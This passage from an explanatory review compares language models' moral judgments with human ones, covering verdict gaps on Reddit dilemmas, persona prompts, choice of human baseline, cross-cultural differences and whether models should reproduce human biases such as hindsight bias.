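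The average gap was 0.25 for the GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. It fell to 0.22 for a mixture that drew each answer at random from one of the ten models, presumably because the models disagreed with one another, which added some spread. The models did well when nearly all commenters agreed, but on the most divisive dilemmas the gap rose to about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the mixture.

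An earlier version of the study, by Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), lists almost equal numbers of dilemmas in five bands, from 50–60% agreement among commenters to 90–100%. The majority's share therefore averages about 75%, and two very different programs would both have an average gap of about 0.25:

| | Most divisive dilemmas | Least divisive dilemmas | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the majority's verdict | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
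| Always splits its answers evenly | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The GPT models did no better on average than either program. Like the program that always gives the majority's verdict, they had their largest gaps where people disagreed most, though the pattern was weaker.

Some of the gap may arise because the models and the commenters read different versions of the posts. The commenters judged the originals, but the models read retellings that GPT-4o-mini wrote without the forum's typical language, which the researchers used to make the posts harder to recognise. In a check, people who read the originals and people who read the retellings gave similar answers about the main facts, but the check didn't test whether they would reach the same verdict. If a retelling removes a selfish tone, for example, readers may judge the writer less harshly.

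The values mentioned in the models' explanations were also less varied than those in people's. Russo and colleagues sorted the values into 60 kinds. The ten most common accounted for 81.6% of the mentions in the models' explanations and 35.2% in people's. Autonomy made up 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

A model should not necessarily vary its verdicts as much as people do. On an evenly split dilemma, a model with a gap of zero would tell half of its users they were right and the other half they were wrong, by chance. This is what a simulated survey needs, but it would be poor advice. Russo and colleagues point out that users often see only one reply, and suggest that a single answer could set out several moral perspectives. A model could give that same answer every time and still represent the minority fairly.

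### What persona prompts restore

Park and colleagues tested whether the uniform answers came from a lack of variety among the simulated respondents. They asked the trolley question again and added a random persona to each prompt, such as a black 50-year-old Christian woman with an advanced degree. The model still answered that the push was impermissible in all 982 runs.

Personas did little for the Reddit dilemmas either. In the 2025 version of the study, the average gap was 0.29 with personas based on commenters' stated age and gender, and 0.27 when the personas also included political leaning, which the researchers inferred from where the commenters posted. Both gaps were larger than those of the GPT models without personas. In the whistleblowing study, Wu and Dreher estimated that a 15.7-year difference in the personas' age changed the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points on a six-point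 scale, and usually by less than 0.10.

Perhaps demographic facts just say little about how someone judges. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Hu and Collier, who found that such facts usually explain less than 10% of the variance when people label texts. If they explain a share R² of the variance in moral judgments, the averages of the demographic groups have a standard deviation of:

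s(groups) = √R² × s(people)

If demographics explain 10% of the variance in people's judgments (R² = 0.10), the standard deviation of the group averages is 0.32 times that of individual people. Even a model that gave every persona the exact average of its group would reproduce less than a third of the human spread, because most of the disagreement would be between people with the same demographic profile.

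Descriptions of what someone values may work better. *Using Large Language Models to Construct Virtual Top Managers* (2026) gave simulated chief executives either one moral priority or a full set. The full sets produced more stable answers and a pattern of effects closer to people's, although the effects were weaker.

Russo and colleagues gave models profiles of weighted values, drawn from the reasons that commenters gave in dilemmas on the same topic. According to the 2025 version, this reduced the average gap from 22 percentage points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on divisive dilemmas. The last figure is surprisingly low, because with 32 independent runs, a model that had exactly the right probability on an evenly split dilemma would still miss by about 7 points on average by chance. The researchers also tested the profiles on the same dataset they drew them from, so the method needs a test on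 new dilemmas.

In Arbel's story about Steve, personas made the importance ratings less concentrated at the top of the scale. Training a model on survey answers is another option, but *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) describes conflicting results on how well simulated answers reproduce the distribution of human answers.

### Which people?

The human baselines in these experiments range from crowd workers to law students, and choosing a different group can reverse a result. Sauter and Schirmer pooled the answers of 132 unpaid volunteers into a single "survey respondent" to compare with models.

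Park and colleagues' data contain an example, although it concerns shopping. Participants said whether they would travel to another branch of a store for a discount on the cheaper of two items. In the original experiment, 68% of 93 participants said they would go, compared with 49% of 3,609 in the later replication. Every run of text-davinci-003 chose to go, so the model matches the majority in the original experiment but not in the replication.

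The same can happen with moral judgments. Wu and Dreher's two human samples differed by 0.34 points in their ratings of how much duty motivated the physician. A model that gives the same rating for both samples must be at least 0.17 points away from one of them. The models' ratings hardly differed between the two, even though the prompts reproduced each sample's version of the story and demographic profile. The human samples differed both in who they were and in how they heard the story, so we can't tell which caused the difference in their ratings.

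Differences between countries are harder still for models. The recent models that Eriksson and colleagues tested made 90 societies look too similar and were poor at identifying the stricter ones. We can combine these two results. The average change in a model's estimate for each point of real difference between societies is:

slope = correlation × (spread of the model's estimates / spread of people's ratings)

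With values in the middle of the reported ranges, this is 0.28 × 0.46, or about 0.13. So if people in two societies differ by two points on how acceptable an act is, we should expect these models' estimates to differ by only about a quarter of a point. A model may therefore match one society well and another badly while giving nearly the same answers for both. Prompting in another language might help, since Almeida and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which GPT-3.5's answers changed with the language of the prompt in ways that cross-cultural research predicted.

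Even a representative sample of one country can be the wrong baseline. If 5% of the public has a certain illness, a sample of 100 contains about five patients, which is too few to show what patients think about consent to its treatment. Researchers would have to recruit additional patients and report their answers separately, or the majority's answers would outweigh theirs.

Expert judgments could also be the standard. Almeida and colleagues suggest that models might match experts better than they match laypeople, because the models may have learned which sources are reliable. The researchers didn't test this, partly because it's unclear whether anyone has expertise in moral reasoning. Lawyers do have expertise in law, so their judgments are the right baseline for predicting how a court will rule on a hidden fee, but not for predicting how customers will react to it.

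Standards written by experts can also be flawed. Professional philosophers wrote the scoring criteria for the dilemmas in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, but 44% of these sets of criteria broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. Rewriting them to follow the rule raised the scores of the same model responses by an average of 18.4 points.

### Should a model copy people's mistakes?

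Whether agreement is desirable depends on what the model is for. A trial lawyer who wants to know how a jury will react to an accident needs a model that reproduces the jurors' hindsight bias, because a model without it would underestimate how negligent the defendant will seem. A model that stands in for survey respondents should also reproduce their biases, because the survey is supposed to record what they think.

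Hindsight bias, if it really is a bias, is a fault in a model that advises a judge. Almeida and colleagues explain why agreement can mislead a developer in this case. Suppose a bad outcome wrongly raises people's negligence ratings by one point and a model's by three. Reducing the model's bias from three points to one improves both its judgment and its agreement with people. Reducing it from one to zero improves its judgment further but reduces its agreement. A developer who stops when agreement is highest will have built a model as biased as people.

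They warn more broadly that a model aligned with misguided intuitions may be as dangerous as one that departs from sound ones. People tend to favour their own group, for example, and a powerful system that shared this tendency could do a lot of harm. They also cite the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu, who argue that science has increased our power faster than our moral attitudes have adapted. The warning is reasonable, but the eight experiments don't measure danger, so they can't show which of the two risks is greater.

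Almeida and colleagues mention the democratic reply only briefly. A fuller version is that ordinary people have to live with decisions about negligence and consent, so their views of what is reasonable should count even when experts disagree. If a developer "corrects" those views, someone unelected is deciding what is correct. One model may also advise millions of people, so an error in its corrected judgment would affect far more cases than a single jury's error.

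This is a good argument against letting developers quietly replace public judgment with their own, but a weaker one for copying people's first reactions to a story. Democratic decisions usually follow some discussion, and people may disown a reaction once they notice what caused it. Shaw and colleagues cite experiments that linked disgusting smells and similar stimuli to disapproval of gay marriage. Critics dispute the validity of this kind of research, but if the effect is real, few people would want a model to reproduce it on their behalf.

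### Which departures are improvements?

Researchers can check some of a model's departures from human judgment against facts, without having to agree about morality. For example, people who know that an accident happened may call it likely, even though records show that the same conduct leads to an accident once in a thousand cases. A model that gives the lower probability is more accurate.

People's judgments after reflection can also serve as a standard. A model that rates the lucky and the unlucky driver as equally negligent disagrees with people who see only one driver, but agrees with people who compare both outcomes, as some of Kneer and Skoczeń's participants did. Those participants largely kept the difference in blame, so this standard doesn't support removing it. The standard also has a weakness, because comparing outcomes side by side may push people to look consistent rather than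 help them think.

The case of deception is less clear. GPT-4 and Gemini Pro gave the answer the experimenter expected more often than people did, and Almeida and colleagues suggest that this might be an improvement. But the models are better judges only if the experimenter was right about every story.

Consent can be judged by two rival standards, the strict theory of autonomy and the views of most laypeople. Three of the models rated Marvin's thoughtless "yes" as less valid than a careful one, which is an improvement by the first standard and a mistake by the second. The models' answers don't help us choose between the standards, because they may only repeat what scholars have written. The choice matters in practice, because a hospital that followed the strict theory would have to question competent patients who had already agreed.

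GPT-4's other departure from human judgments about consent is easier to assess. Its ratings depended less than people's did on whether a person was capable of thinking the decision through. Scholars and laypeople both think this capacity matters, so neither standard supports giving it less weight. Checking a departure against several standards can settle cases like this one, but where the standards conflict, someone still has to choose between them and defend the choice.

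A developer may be able to avoid part of the conflict by asking a model separately what is right and what people would do. For example, a model could predict that a jury will find a driver negligent and still advise a judge that he wasn't. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates these two questions and also examines what the model itself would decide. The study collected no human responses, so it can't show whether the models' predictions about people were accurate.
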